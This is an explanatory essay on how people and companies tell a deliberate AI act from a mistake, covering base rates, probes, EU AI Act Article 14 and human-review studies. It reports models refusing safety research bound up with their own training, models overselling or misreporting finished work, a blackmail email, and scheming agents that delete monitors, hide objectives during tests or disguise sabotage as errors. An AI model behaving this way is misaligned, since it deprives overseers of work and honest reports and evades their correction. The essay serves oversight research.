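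Evaluators also look for bad motives before a model's release. AISI gave three Claude models, including a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, opportunities to sabotage safety research. None did, but Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to do the research, citing concerns such as its direction or their involvement in their own training. Evaluators then have to decide whether such a refusal reflects a moral concern, an attempt to resist change, or something else. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a 2026 essay on investigating such cases, notes that Anthropic examined similar refusals by Opus 4.6 and found that the model may have taken the requests for attempts to trick it.

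A programmer who approves a coding agent's changes also judges intent, on a smaller scale, since she usually assumes the agent was trying to do what she asked. People also use motives to assign blame. In the story about an AI that hacked bank accounts, participants blamed the AI more than the user who had told it to make money. If a company can say its model chose to do harm, people may pay less attention to those who gave the model access to the accounts.

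### Two errors

An overseer can mistake an error for a deliberate act, meaning one the model knew went against what people wanted, or the reverse.

If a company wrongly concludes that an act was deliberate, it may withdraw a useful model or spend months trying to remove a motive the model never had. The real cause, such as an ambiguous instruction, remains unfixed. False accusations also make people less likely to believe true ones. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that reasonable people will start out sceptical of any claim that a model meant to do harm, and that a history of sensational claims will make them more sceptical.

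If a company concludes that a model's deliberate act was a mistake, it will probably choose a simple fix that a scheming model can get around. The model also stays in use, perhaps with more access than before. How much this matters depends on what the model can do. A deliberate act by an agent that drafts newsletters is much less dangerous than one by an agent that maintains the company's security software.

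### A thousand alarming acts

Suppose a company collects 1,000 alarming acts by its models, of which 20 were deliberate. Its reviewers recognise 80 percent of the deliberate acts and wrongly accuse the model in 30 percent of the other cases. They make 16 correct accusations and 294 wrong ones, so only about 5 percent of their accusations are right. They also miss four deliberate acts.

The accusations are mostly wrong because mistakes outnumber deliberate acts by 49 to 1. If *b* is the share of acts that are deliberate, *h* the share of those that reviewers catch and *f* the share of mistakes that they call deliberate, then

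share of accusations that are right = bh / (bh + (1 − b)f)

The table keeps *h* at 80 percent and varies the other two.

| Deliberate acts per 1,000 | Deliberate acts missed | Accusations right if f = 30% | If f = 10% | If f = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 5% | 14% | 62% |
| 100 | 20 | 23% | 47% | 90% |
| 500 | 100 | 73% | 89% | 99% |

When deliberate acts are rare, catching more of them hardly makes accusations more accurate. If reviewers caught all 20 deliberate acts but still accused 30 percent of the rest, only 6 percent of their accusations would be right. The reviewers are right much more often when they call an act a mistake, mostly because so few acts are deliberate. Only four of the 690 acts they call mistakes were deliberate, but someone who called every act a mistake without looking would still be right 98 percent of the time.

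The value of these reviewers depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose a wrong accusation does one unit of harm, a missed deliberate act does *c* units, and correct verdicts do none. The reviewers' errors then do 294 + 4*c* units of harm, compared with 20*c* for never accusing a model and 980 for always accusing it. The reviewers do better than both policies only if *c* is between about 18 and 171. The company should treat every act as a mistake if *c* is lower than that, and as deliberate if it is higher.

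The company could also treat an accusation as a reason to investigate further. One accusation by these reviewers raises the probability that an act was deliberate from 2 to about 5 percent. Raising it above 90 percent would take seven independent accusations.

These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. People have found benign explanations for many alarming acts, but the published cases are not a random sample. The base rate also depends on how acts reach the reviewers. If OpenAI's monitor had wrongly flagged one session in a thousand, it would have sent reviewers tens of thousands of false alarms. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* says a low false-alarm rate is necessary for investigating motives at all, because each investigation takes so much work.

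### Does the motive matter?

Some people would judge only a model's actions and their consequences, not its motives. If an agent deletes a customer's records, the customer has lost them whatever the agent was trying to do. Many safeguards also work without anyone having to infer the agent's motives, because they apply whether it is confused or scheming. For example, *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends limiting which tools an agent can use, requiring human approval for consequential actions and keeping logs.

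This approach suits much everyday misbehaviour. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, complains that models oversell their work, fail to mention problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't. It calls them misaligned "in a mundane behavioral sense", which is broader than the sense that depends on what the model knew. But a user who has received half a program can tell that she can't rely on the model without knowing whether it is misaligned in the narrower sense. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which grew out of a seminar of researchers from fields including law, psychology and computer science, likewise describes error detection as identifying inadequate behaviour and deciding whether to override the system.

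But the same act can predict different behaviour depending on the reason for it. The coding agent, for example, might delete its monitor either to speed up a computer or to escape monitoring. Judging by outcomes also makes it easy to ignore a deliberate attempt that failed. CSIS itself concedes that containment doesn't solve misalignment. It wants common templates for classifying and reporting misbehaviour because it thinks policymakers may overreact or do nothing without clearer distinctions.

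*If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that investigators should establish the model's motive because the right remedy depends on it. Critics of such investigations say that companies won't withdraw a profitable model whatever anyone finds. The essay responds that companies have many other options, such as accepting a less useful model in exchange for closer monitoring, or giving their safety teams more staff and computing power. It adds that executives who dismiss theoretical arguments about misaligned AI might respond differently to a well-documented case in their own company.

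But investigators may not be able to establish the motive in the cases that matter most. A capable model that meant to do harm would probably act where it could plausibly claim to have made a mistake. There may also be no single motive to find. The essay allows that one part of a model's computation might drive an act while another represents disapproval of it. It tries to avoid this difficulty by defining motives much as Dennett would, as simple factors that help explain a model's behaviour across many situations. That definition is enough for predicting where the model will misbehave next, but it may not be enough for telling misalignment from a mistake, because that depends on what the model knew at the time.

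A company can use these two approaches in sequence. It can first restrict an agent based on what the agent did, since that decision can't wait for an investigation. It can then investigate the motive before deciding whether to lift the restrictions, because that decision is hard to make well without an investigation.

### Evidence that others can check

People who agree that motives matter disagree about what should count as evidence of them. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that only bad behaviour that people can recognise will persuade a company to take costly action. Suppose a method for reading a model's internal activity indicates that a proposed action would have terrible consequences, and that this is unlikely to be an accident. The essay argues that, however well researchers had tested the method, executives probably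 wouldn't act if nobody could see how the action would cause those consequences, even after an explanation.

On this view, internal evidence is most useful for finding behavioural evidence. It might lead researchers to a situation where the model does something plainly wrong, which others can then observe. Researchers would have to show that they hadn't searched too hard, because enough searching might make any model look misaligned.

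The essay concedes that this standard has a limit. If a model's harmful acts are too subtle or complex for people to understand what is wrong with them, the model can continue without leaving any evidence that would convince them. Evidence that does convince people can still mislead them. Everyone can recognise a blackmail email, but many would misread the motive, as they could easily have done in Anthropic's experiment. Outsiders can check that the email exists, but to check an explanation of it, they need to be able to rerun the model in altered situations.

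Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that some claims need evidence from inside the model. They accept that behavioural tests are enough to show that a model has a capability or to bound its demographic bias. But a model that hides an objective throughout a test leaves the same record as a model that never had one, so passing the test can't establish that a hidden objective is absent. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, treats this as an identifiability problem, like recovering a reward function from behaviour, but one where the system can also respond to signs that it is being evaluated. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about a model that optimises for appearing safe.

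Seth and Sankarapu cite promising results for *linear probes*, simple statistical detectors that read a model's internal activity. In one study, probes caught between 95 and 99 percent of strategically deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. If reviewers of the 1,000 alarming acts matched those rates, they would catch 19 or 20 of the deliberate acts and make about ten false accusations, so about two-thirds of their accusations would be right, compared with 5 percent before.

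The rates probably would not carry over. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that testing a detector requires examples that people can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They argue that the field lacks such examples and that the proposed workarounds are insufficient on their own. The problem is nearly circular because researchers need to know some models' motives before they can trust a tool for finding motives. Even if the probes wrongly flagged just 10 percent of the mistakes, only about 16 percent of accusations would be right.

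Seth and Sankarapu propose that laws should limit the weight given to behavioural evidence, and that developers should give outside evaluators enough access to run probes and to compare a model before and after training. They don't claim that internal evidence can settle what a model intends yet. The case for these proposals is strongest for release decisions, where a developer wants to say that a model has no hidden objective. It is weaker when a model has already done something wrong, because investigators can then test explanations of that act by changing the situation.

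### Article 14

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of *high-risk* AI systems, which include software for filtering job applications. A company that provides such a system must enable the people overseeing it to understand its capacities and limits, "correctly interpret" its output, decide not to use that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, which the article describes as a tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The current text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page.

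The article tells overseers to look for "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". It doesn't mention motives, so a recruiter could comply without any view of the shortlisting program's intent. She would still need to interpret the program's output correctly, and Seth and Sankarapu object that the article doesn't say how accurate an interpretation has to be or how anyone should check it. A picture highlighting the parts of an input that a model supposedly attended to might satisfy the wording without revealing much. Explanations can also increase people's confidence far more than their accuracy, so supplying one doesn't ensure a correct interpretation.

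These duties don't apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation delayed them. It came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment. For AI in regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. The delay was partly because standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply.

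Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they doubt it will do much about automation bias. The provider must enable overseers to be aware of the bias, although it also depends on an overseer's motivation and how her employer organises the work. A provider can put a warning in the manual but can't control whether a manager gives a recruiter ten seconds or ten minutes for each application.

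The duty will also be hard to enforce. To prove that an overseer relied too much on a system, a court would need to know what she should have decided, and for many decisions nobody can say. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI, and ask whether the law should regulate the risk of automation bias directly.

The warning in Article 14 also covers only too much trust in an agent, which may lead an overseer to approve a deliberate act as routine. It doesn't cover the opposite error of reading schemes into ordinary faults, which accounted for 294 of the 298 errors in the invented example.

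### Can people do what the law asks?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. The evidence suggested that people can't do the oversight that the policies call for. Green also found that requiring it anyway makes faulty algorithms seem acceptable. An agency can adopt a bad system because a person will check its decisions, then blame that person when something goes wrong, so that both the agency and the company that sold the system avoid responsibility.

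Green proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval. This would prevent an agency from assuming that a caseworker can spot errors. But once the system was in use, the caseworker would still need some way of judging strange decisions in individual cases.

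Green's evidence predates the current generation of AI agents, but newer results also suggest that people miss a lot. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained an error that made the supplied tests fail, with a comment pointing out the problem. In the remaining two, it contained an error but still passed the tests. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions, and they could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

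They fixed the hidden error in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39 percent. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the finished program at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was nearly as high when they missed the error as when they fixed it. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked predicted success somewhat better, averaging 4.14 when they fixed the error and 3.49 when they didn't.

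People averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time may have gone into repairing the code, so the difference doesn't prove that slower checking would help everyone. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the hidden errors and the six beginners fixed 17 percent, though both groups were small. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

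Participants fixed 28 percent of the hidden errors before they saw the results of their first three tasks and 51 percent afterwards. Seeing the results may have helped, but practice could also explain the improvement. A visible failure seems to have made people more careful for only a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors when the previous task had failed its tests, but one of 11 when a task with correct code came between the failed task and the one with the hidden error. Those 11 tasks involved six people, and some errors were much harder to find than others, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

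An overseer who doesn't notice an error won't ask about the motive behind it. Code that a model has sabotaged well would be plausible and pass the tests, much like the code in these tasks. Reviewers can therefore miss a deliberate act because they noticed nothing wrong, not only because they judged it a mistake. The four misses in the invented example don't include such cases, because the example began with acts that had already alarmed someone.

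Many companies depend on this kind of checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 AI agent systems in use, of which 74 percent relied mainly on people to evaluate their work. Most ran for no more than ten steps before someone intervened. Accuracy alone doesn't show how much human review a system will need. In another study the paper cites, two systems differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy when working alone, but people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's to reach a reliability target of 76 percent.

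*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) cautions that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks and that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI at work. A professional who knows her own code may notice more than a lab volunteer, but she may also be busier, and she usually won't be looking for planted errors.

Dissanayake and colleagues tested whether people found an agent's errors, but did not ask them whether the errors were deliberate. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a rough method for testing judgements of motive. In one version, an agent has to repay a friend by email address, and its prompt also tells it to send money secretly to an address that differs by one letter. In the other, the agent just repays the friend, and the researchers then edit the record to replace the right address with the wrong one throughout.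 In both records the agent appears to have paid the wrong address, but only the first agent meant to. With enough pairs like this, researchers could measure how often reviewers accuse the innocent agent and how often they clear the guilty one.
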